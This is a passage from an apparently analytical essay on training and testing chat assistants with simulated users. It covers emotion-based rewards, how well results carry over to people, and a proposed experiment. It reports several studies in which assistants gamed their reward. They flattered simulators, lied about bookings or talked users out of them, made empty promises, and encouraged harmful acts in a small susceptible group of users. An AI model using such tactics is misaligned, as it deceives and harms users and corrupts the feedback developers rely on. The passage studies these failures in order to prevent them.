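Wang and colleagues write that their simulator may respond well to general encouragement even when the encouragement doesn't serve the character's goal. To see whether this mattered, they built a stricter version that reveals less and improves its mood only when the assistant addresses the goal. The ordinary version reacted positively to 52% of a set of supportive replies and the stricter one to 33%. The best assistant scored 79.2 with the ordinary version and 59.6 with the stricter one. Some drop is expected with a stricter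 simulator, so this doesn't prove that the assistant was exploiting the ordinary one. An assistant trained on the stricter version scored only 44.7 on the stricter test, perhaps because it so rarely got positive feedback to learn from.

A booking assistant provides clearer evidence because it has a task that a program can check. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a simulated user that labels its own emotion after every reply. Positive emotions count as +1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1. During training, they compared the emotions produced by several replies at the same point in a conversation. The last column in the table shows the rate at which replies left out or invented details.

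| Reward in reinforcement learning | Tasks completed | Average emotion | Errors in replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Emotion only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Task success only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

The assistant trained on emotion alone had the happiest simulated users but completed the fewest tasks, so better simulated feelings don't guarantee better service. Feng and colleagues suggest that these users can react positively even when a reply contains invented or incomplete information. An emotion reward doesn't always make the service worse, though. With a different base model, Phi-3.5-mini, it raised task completion from 47.5% to 49.8%, but errors also rose.

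Switching simulators is another way to look for exploits, because a tactic that works on only one model should fail on another. Zhu and colleagues trained two assistants with Qwen3-Max as the user, then tested them with both Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The smaller assistant kept about 90% of its gain when the simulator changed, while the larger one kept only about half. The larger assistant scored 28.7 with Qwen3-Max, ahead of all 15 models on the EIBench leaderboard, but 18.9 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, behind seven of them. Zhu and colleagues broke down the smaller assistant's results by scenario and found that its score fell most in comforting people and getting to know strangers, where warmth matters most.

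Zhu and colleagues also tried their smaller assistant on the test that RLVER used, where its score rose from 16.3 to 28.7. RLVER's best assistant started from a similar score and reached 79.2. Yet on EIBench's own comforting scenarios, Zhu and colleagues' assistant had improved from −43.3 to +43.5. The comparison is rough because the base models and instructions differ, but pleasing one simulated user seems to be partly a different skill from pleasing another.

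Each simulator also favored its own model. Qwen3-Max came third on the leaderboard when it played the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second when it played the user and tenth when Qwen3-Max did. An assistant trained on a simulator from its own model family could therefore score higher without getting better at supporting people.

Zhu and colleagues also collected human judgments of the 15 leaderboard models. Annotators played the user in 4,416 comparisons, talking to two models side by side and choosing the better one. The human ranking correlated at 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's ranking and 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, excluding each simulator's own model. Two small Qwen models came last in all three rankings, and without them the correlations calculated from the published ranks fall to about 0.71 and 0.52.

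People preferred Gemini models, which both simulators had ranked lower. Zhu and colleagues suggest, based on a sample of conversations, that people liked phrases such as "let's figure this out together," which put the assistant on the user's side. If so, the simulators responded too weakly to this kind of warmth, and training an assistant on them would reward it too little. The comparisons did not include the assistants trained on EIBench. Wang and colleagues report no test of their assistants on people either.

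A more direct test would add a compliment to a reply and measure how much the emotion score changes. People playing the same character would rate their own feelings after both versions, and comparing the two changes would give an effect ratio for flattery. No published study of these systems appears to have done this.

### Simulated users with a weakness

Williams and colleagues had already shown in 2024 how far an assistant can go to please a simulated user. Their reward was a rating the simulated user gave in character, not an emotion score, but it puts similar pressure on the assistant. Besides the failed bookings, they tested users who told a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling or theft, users who asked whether to try something risky, and users whose political questions revealed their own views.

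The assistant started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been safety-trained. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged harmful behavior in the therapy conversations and agreed with extreme political opinions. When a simulated pharmacist with a lottery addiction asked whether it would be all right to take medication from work and sell it, the trained assistant called the plan clever. Training also produced harmful behavior in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

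Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging harmful behavior, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy users into a susceptible group, which gave good ratings for such encouragement, and a group that did not. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behavior in that 2% and to treat the others properly.

Williams and colleagues wrote this susceptibility into the simulated users. They gave the two groups different rating instructions and had another model describe the susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on the therapist. The assistant could read these descriptions. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people would reward such encouragement, but it does show that an assistant can find a weakness in a small part of the population if it has some way to identify the susceptible users.

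Almost any difference between users can help an assistant learn to target the susceptible ones. In one follow-up experiment, the only visible difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the assistant learned the harmful behavior even faster than when the descriptions mentioned gullibility. In another, both groups started with identical texts, so the assistant could tell them apart only by how they responded during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

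The result of the booking experiment doesn't depend on a gullible minority, because neither the simulated user nor a person in the same position could see the assistant's failed attempt to book. An EIBench example has a similar limitation. A customer demands a refund after the deadline, and the trained assistant keeps to the policy but promises to report a missing feature and credit the customer for wasted time. The simulated customer calms down but can't find out whether the credit ever arrives, so an empty promise would have earned the same score.

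Safeguards were only partly effective. Adding conversations from safety datasets, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, the assistant then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of them instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't detect the problem either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant scored about the same on them as before training.

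Later work has found related problems without including a group of especially gullible users. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant learned to make false claims to customers who had not yet seen how their purchase turned out, and training with Feng and colleagues' emotion reward left users cheerful but their bookings unfinished. RLVER is supposed to teach a skill that includes working out what a character secretly wants. But an assistant that detects a user's need for reassurance can use that knowledge to comfort them or to win approval for bad advice, and the emotion score rewards both.

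The 2% result also limits what an average effect ratio can predict. Suppose uncritical reassurance raises the ratings of 2% of users by 5 points and lowers everyone else's by 1 point. The average effect is −0.88, so a developer would expect training to discourage such reassurance. But an assistant that can recognize the 2% will still learn to reassure them uncritically. Developers would have to measure the effect separately for different kinds of users, and a simulator that matched people only on average could miss the users at risk.

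## Whether what is learned from simulators carries over to people

Suh and colleagues tested their trained assistants on people, which RLVER and EIBench did not do. They designed the experiment so that the assistants differed only in the simulator used to train them.

### One assistant, four simulators

Every assistant started as the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and was trained with the same judges, scoring rubric and algorithm. Three of the simulated users were role-playing simulators. The first, a basic one, wrote all its own messages. The second took its opening message from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and wrote the rest. The third did the same but also received a random persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.

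The fourth simulator, SFTUser, used the same 14-billion-parameter model as the role-players, but further trained on the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations. Its conversations also opened with a real message.

Suh and colleagues then gave the assistants 1,024 tasks from WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users. Each task has a checklist of about 11 requirements. Three language models that had not served as judges in training voted on which requirements each reply met.

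| Simulator used in training | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 56.6% |
| Role-player with real openings and personas | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned (SFTUser) | 61.5% |

There was only one training run per simulator, so chance could explain some of these differences. But the order was the same when Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller assistant.

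The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the basic role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and not significant in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics depends mostly on problem-solving ability, while a good story depends on following what the user wants. WildBench may also favor SFTUser a little, because its tasks come from the same population of users whose messages SFTUser learned to imitate.

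### What people preferred

In the human study, 283 people recruited online each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. At every turn, two unnamed assistants replied side by side. The participant chose the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. A tie counted as half a win for each assistant.

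| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with SFTUser, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with SFTUser, against trained with the basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training on roughly 100,000 simulated conversations with the role-player produced no improvement that people noticed. Participants often liked the resulting assistant's complete, tidy drafts but found them stiff and full of bullet points. They described the SFTUser-trained assistant as more personal and more attentive to the conversation, though some found its responses too long or too literary.

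The role-player in this comparison was the weakest of the three. It also invented its opening messages, while SFTUser's were real, so the 57.3% reflects both fine-tuning and real openings. On WildBench, real openings alone closed 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the two assistants, and personas closed another 1.1. An assistant trained with the best role-player might have beaten the untrained one with people too. The benchmark showed the largest gaps in writing, so the result may not extend to tasks with a right answer.

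Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator, by having it write the next reply in real WildChat conversations and having the judges score that reply. It met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements, about the same as the SFTUser-trained assistant. WildBench suits this method because it also tests a single reply to a real conversation. In whole conversations with simulated users, the SFTUser-trained assistant scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher on a 100-point scale. Nobody compared the two assistants in tests with human users, so it is unclear how much training with a simulator helps people beyond training on real conversations.

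### Larger simulators and unfamiliar ones

Assistants trained with larger fine-tuned simulators met more of the requirements: 60.7% with 7 billion parameters, 61.5% with 14 billion and 64.8% with 32 billion. For the role-player with personas, Suh and colleagues switched to the newer Qwen3 models, which are much more capable than the original. The assistants then met 57.5% with the 14-billion version and 59.2% with the 32-billion version, compared with 57.7% before, and neither change was significant. The larger fine-tuned models were better at predicting what real users wrote, but the more fluent writing of a stronger general-purpose model doesn't make its messages more like a user's.

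Suh and colleagues tested each assistant with all the simulators to find out whether it had adapted to one in particular. They added a second fine-tuned simulator, which was built from later conversations with different assistants and was not used in training. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100.

| Assistant trained with | Tested with basic role-player | Tested with SFTUser | Tested with second fine-tuned simulator |
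|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with real openings and personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| SFTUser | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the basic role-player looks as good as the one trained with SFTUser when the basic role-player also acts as the user in testing. When either fine-tuned simulator acts as the user, that assistant scores almost 10 points lower than the other. Suh and colleagues therefore recommend testing an assistant with simulators it was not trained with, as a practical substitute for testing with people.

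Using simulators in place of people worked for ranking these assistants but not for measuring how much they had improved. With both fine-tuned simulators, the assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, yet people had no preference between the two. A likely reason is that the same two judges provided both the training reward and the scores in this test. Changing the simulator doesn't expose tactics that earn high scores from those judges, such as writing long, tidy drafts.

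An experiment in *LOGIGEN* (2026) suggests that predictable simulators are easier to exploit. An agent trained with a nearly deterministic simulated user kept scoring well with that simulator but got worse when GPT-4.1 played the user. When the same simulator chose its words more randomly, the agent earned lower rewards in training but maintained its performance with GPT-4.1 and eventually did better than the other agent. This is another drawback of saturation, since an assistant that always gets the same reaction can learn to handle little besides that reaction.

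### Simulated messages and simulated ratings

In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, LLM judges provided the reward, and the simulated users didn't rate anything. The 58% win rate is therefore evidence that realistic user messages help in training, but it doesn't show whether simulated ratings help.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) used the simulated user's own ratings as the reward. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on WildChat so that, before each message, the simulator writes what the user thinks of the last reply and rates it from 1 to 5. WildChat contains no ratings, so they used Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer them from the conversations.

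In one study, a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant was trained with different 4-billion-parameter simulators. The reward was either the simulated user's average rating over the conversation or a separate judge's average score. Before this training, the assistant met 28.8% of the WildBench requirements.

| Simulated user | Reward from a judge | Reward from the user's own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 39.8% | 40.5% |
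| Fine-tuned to write messages | 40.6% | – |
| Fine-tuned to write messages and ratings | 41.1% | 41.4% |

Training on the simulated users' own ratings worked about as well as training on the judge's and needed less than half the computation. But a language model marked the checklist and no people tried the assistants, so the result can't show whether the assistants also learned tactics that please users without helping them.

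The advantage of fine-tuning was also much smaller here. When a judge supplied the reward, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.8 points higher on requirements met than the one trained with the role-player. The difference was 5.1 points in the closest comparison by Suh and colleagues, which used an assistant of the same size and real opening messages. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues used smaller simulators and scored every turn, which may explain some of the gap between the two results.

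The simulators' ratings were compared with human ratings on 909 conversations from *SimulatorArena* (2025), in which people rated assistants that had tutored them in mathematics or helped them write documents. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.38 for the four-billion-parameter simulator trained to give ratings and 0.24 for a role-player of the same size. At 27 billion parameters, the difference was small (0.38 and 0.34).

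A simulator trained this way may have learned little about mood. Gemini inferred the ratings from text, and people often don't mention their mood when they ask a chatbot for help. Observers in the clothes-shopping study could tell little about shoppers' satisfaction from the transcripts. These simulators may therefore underreact to moods that users don't express and overreact to those they do, but nobody has measured either reaction.

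### A useful simulator with a low similarity score

SFTUser's success seems to conflict with the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues. UserLM-8B, a close relative of SFTUser, scored only 62.0 on their User-Sim Index, while the best role-player scored 76.0.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8B to predict the user's messages, rather than the assistant's replies, in 343,951 WildChat conversations. They gave the model the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted, and also trained it to recognize when to end the conversation. Suh and colleagues used much the same method.

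UserLM-8B writes much more like a person than GPT-4o does when it plays the user. A detector of AI-written text gave UserLM-8B's opening messages an average 80% probability of being human-written, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. UserLM-8B is also harder to assist. On a set of coding and mathematics tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 57.4% when UserLM-8B played the user, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user.

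Naous, Laban and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they didn't have people do the same tasks. UserLM-8B left out more of the necessary information than GPT-4o did and much more often added demands that weren't part of the task. The simulator may therefore have caused some of the assistant's failures.

These habits matter more in customer service, where the instructions are far more detailed than the short summaries UserLM-8B learned from. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, UserLM-8B put nearly twice as many details, such as order numbers, into each message as people did. It did better on reactions to the agent's errors, scoring 80.0 to GPT-4o's 72.4.

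*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested UserLM-8B and SFTUser on the same tasks. It counted a conversation as valid if the simulated user conveyed at least 80% of the required information, ended the conversation, made no basic errors such as switching to the assistant's role, and passed as human with at least one of three detectors.

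| User | Information conveyed | Passed as human | Valid when the task has one piece of information | Valid when it has seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, role-playing | 80% | 10% | 35% | 0% |
| UserLM-8B | 64% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| SFTUser | 61% | 41% | 56% | 1% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88% | 72% | 91% | 13% |
| People | 96% | 100% | 88% | 82% |

SFTUser has the same weakness as UserLM-8B, so it would probably also score low on the User-Sim Index. Suh and colleagues expect it to have trouble with the long instructions in customer-service tests. The results seem to conflict mostly because the tasks differ. A simulated user who wants help with a story can drift from the original request and still give an assistant useful practice, but a simulated customer who forgets the travel date makes the task impossible.

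Some similarities the index counts may also not matter for training. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of similarity with the quality of the resulting assistants. Simulators that resembled people in message length, in meaning and in when they ended conversations tended to train better assistants. Resemblance in word length and capitalization did not predict the assistant's quality.

Trained simulators don't always score low on the User-Sim Index. The eight-billion-parameter simulator in *OdysSim* (2026) nearly matches the leading role-player on the index, and it reacts to the agent's behavior more like a person than any other simulator in the comparison does.

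Gul and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train UserLM-2.0, a simulated user, to stay on task. Part of the reward depended on whether a detector classified its messages as human-written. When the detector stayed fixed, the simulator earned the full reward for sounding natural within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns, but other detectors rarely classified those messages as human-written. Retraining the detector every 25 steps solved much of the problem. An assistant trained on a simulated user's ratings could exploit the simulator in the same way if the simulator doesn't change.

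### A simple model of transfer

None of these studies measured an effect ratio and then tested the resulting assistant on people. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate what to expect from such a study.

Suppose that just before the rating, an assistant can invite the user to recall something pleasant. This improves the rating but takes attention and space away from the task. Let m be the strength of the tactic, from an occasional remark to a long digression. The tactic adds b × m to the rating through mood and costs k × m² ÷ 2 in quality, so a small dose costs very little and a large one costs a lot. Raters notice the lost quality and subtract it:

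change in rating = b × m − k × m² ÷ 2

The effect of mood is b_S for the simulator and b_H for people, and the effect ratio is L = b_S ÷ b_H. Training increases m until any more of the tactic would cost as much in simulated ratings as it adds, which happens at m = b_S ÷ k. People then respond to that amount of the tactic with their own sensitivity:

change in human rating = b_H × m − k × m² ÷ 2 = (b_H² ÷ k) × (L − L² ÷ 2)

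With b_H = 0.2 and k = 1, the results in rating points are as follows.

| Effect ratio L | Strength m | Change in simulated rating | Change in human rating | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (insensitive) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 (understated) | 0.1 | +0.005 | +0.015 | −0.005 |
| 1 (faithful) | 0.2 | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| 2 (overstated) | 0.4 | +0.08 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 3 (overstated) | 0.6 | +0.18 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
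| −1 (reversed) | −0.2 | +0.02 | −0.06 | −0.02 |

Human ratings rise most when the simulator reproduces mood and context effects faithfully, because the assistant then learns exactly how much to use those effects to get the highest ratings from people. The quality of the assistant falls, but a developer who tests it on people and collects only their ratings will see an improvement. A larger sample would not correct this mistake, because people really do give higher ratings.

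Training with a simulator that has a ratio of 3 makes the assistant overuse the tactic. Simulated ratings rise while human ratings fall, which alerts the developer to the problem. But quality falls nine times as much as with the faithful simulator, so this warning is no reason to prefer a simulator that exaggerates. With a ratio of 2, quality falls substantially while human ratings stay the same.

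With the reversed simulator, m is negative, so the assistant does the opposite of the tactic, perhaps by ending unpleasantly. People dislike this, and their ratings fall by more than the loss of quality alone would explain.

The model assumes that the simulator's ratings respond to quality as strongly as people's do. If they fall only a third as much when quality drops, the assistant will use three times as much of the tactic. A simulator that responds to mood exactly as people do would then have the same effect as one that responds to quality correctly but to mood three times as strongly as people do.

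People may also fail to notice a loss of quality, as they did when the shopping assistant misled them about products. If people notice only half of the loss while the simulator's ratings reflect all of it, people's ratings still rise by 0.03 points at a ratio of 3 and no longer signal the loss.

Real training can also stop before it reaches the best dose. The model gives every user the same dose, whereas Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to single out susceptible users.

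### Different requirements for testing and reward

In the model, the safest simulator to train on has an effect ratio of 0, but the same simulator could mislead a developer who uses it for testing. Suppose the developer wants to know whether an assistant could inflate its ratings by getting users to recall pleasant events. The simulator's ratings don't rise, so the developer concludes that the tactic doesn't work and starts training on ratings from real users. Real users' ratings do rise, and the assistant learns to use the tactic.

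This suggests that simulated users should share human biases when they serve as testers but not when they provide the reward. I think that is nearly right, but "tester" covers two jobs. A simulator that predicts how people will rate an assistant should share their biases, including the unreasonable ones. A simulator that measures how good the assistant is should not, because it would then make the same mistakes people do.

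An assistant has to learn to deal with people who are irritable, leave things out or give up early, so simulated users should write like such people in both training and testing. The score, however, should ignore an irrelevant mood. Suh and colleagues combine a simulator trained on real messages with separate judges, which fits this division between messages and score fairly well, although LLM judges have biases of their own.

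Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, also argue that training and testing need different simulators. They say a training simulator should behave as much like real users as possible, while a testing simulator should predict how often an assistant will succeed with real users. Their training goal is compatible with an unbiased reward because it concerns what the user does, not how the conversation is scored.

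The study compared small statistical simulators on two goals, similarity and accurate prediction, using five collections of dialogues. In 60% of the comparisons, the simulators' rankings on the two goals were broadly opposite. This is weak evidence, because each comparison ranked only four simulators and a formula with hand-picked weights determined which dialogues had succeeded. But it shows that a simulator can rank first on one goal and last on the other.

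One objection to removing human biases from the reward is that someone has to decide which reactions are biases. A correction that also removed justified irritation would hide bad service, and in emotional support, a better mood may even be the purpose of the conversation.

In the model, the assistant trained on the faithful simulator is worse than the one trained on the insensitive simulator, but people rate it 0.02 points higher. A company that chooses between them by live ratings will therefore pick the worse one, and careful training won't help unless the company also measures quality in some other way.

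If a simulator with human-like biases gives an assistant higher ratings after training while a separate measure of quality stays flat or falls, the developer should look for a tactic that raises ratings without improving quality. The simulator has to be accurate for this to work, and only a comparison with people can show that it is. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the full set of tests with simulators and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of assistants holds.

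### How to test transfer directly

A direct test needs a manipulation that is unrelated to the quality of the help, that works in the same form for people and simulators, and that an assistant could learn to use. Inviting the user to recall a pleasant event meets all three conditions and is easy to add to a conversation or remove from one.

In the first stage, people and simulated users do the same tasks with the same untrained assistant. A random half of each group gets the invitation just before the rating, and the other half gets a neutral remark of the same length. The rating form is identical for everyone. The experimenter also makes the assistant leave out some required information for a separately chosen random half. The invitation gives the effect ratio for mood, and the omissions show whether the simulator responds to quality as people do. The experimenter can then publish a prediction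 before any training.

The second stage trains copies of the assistant, some with the simulated users' ratings as the reward and others with a quality score that mood can't influence. Each version needs several training runs, because an assistant may find a tactic by luck in one run and miss it in the next. The untrained assistant should also offer the invitation in a small share of its conversations, perhaps 5%, since training can't reinforce something that never occurs. How often the trained assistants offer the invitation shows how strongly they learned the tactic.

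In the third stage, new participants are randomly assigned to an assistant, use it and rate it. Each task needs a result that can be checked without asking the participant, such as a summary that has to keep ten particular facts or a travel plan that has to stay within a budget. Specialists who see only the finished work could judge aspects that a program can't check. None of these measures should contribute to the reward of the assistants trained on simulated ratings.

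Training will probably also make the assistants better at the tasks, which could hide the effect of the tactic. Another group of people should therefore use the assistant trained on simulated ratings with a filter that replaces its invitations with neutral remarks. If ratings are lower with the filter even though the work is at least as good, the assistant learned an exploit that carries over to people.

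Small effects require many participants. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed is:

people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 would require about 393 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 would require about 1,570. At the $10 that Suh and colleagues paid each participant, a study with four groups would cost about $16,000 for the larger effect or $63,000 for the smaller one. Training would add to the cost, since each of their runs took about three days on eight graphics processors.

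These sample sizes are enough to detect an effect but not to precisely estimate the ratio of the simulator's effect to the human effect. If the effect is 0.2 for both, then with 393 people per group the 95% interval for the human effect runs from about 0.06 to 0.34, so the true ratio could range from 0.6 to more than 3. With 1,570 per group, the ratio's range narrows to about 0.7 to 1.5, which is enough to distinguish a faithful simulator from one that doubles the effect.

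The overall change in ratings could be even harder to detect. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, detecting the model's drop of 0.06 would take about 4,400 people per group, and detecting the rise of 0.02 would take about 39,000. The filter and the separate measure of quality are therefore essential, and it makes sense to start with a manipulation that has a large effect on people.

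Having each participant use two assistants would reduce the number of participants needed. Suh and colleagues detected a difference with fewer than 300 people using a side-by-side method. But a user who sees a plain reply next to a flattering one may notice the flattery more easily than in ordinary use, where there is no second reply to compare. If participants instead use the assistants one after the other, their mood from the first conversation could affect their rating of the second.

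The simulator needs to be checked again after the assistant is trained. Suh and colleagues warn that an assistant can exploit the errors a fine-tuned simulator makes in conversations unlike those it learned from. The simulator's ratings could be exploited in the same way. Meshi and colleagues' counterfactual validation tests for such failures with an unfamiliar assistant, and the trained assistant can be used for that here. Repeating the first stage with it would show whether the effect ratio from before training still holds.
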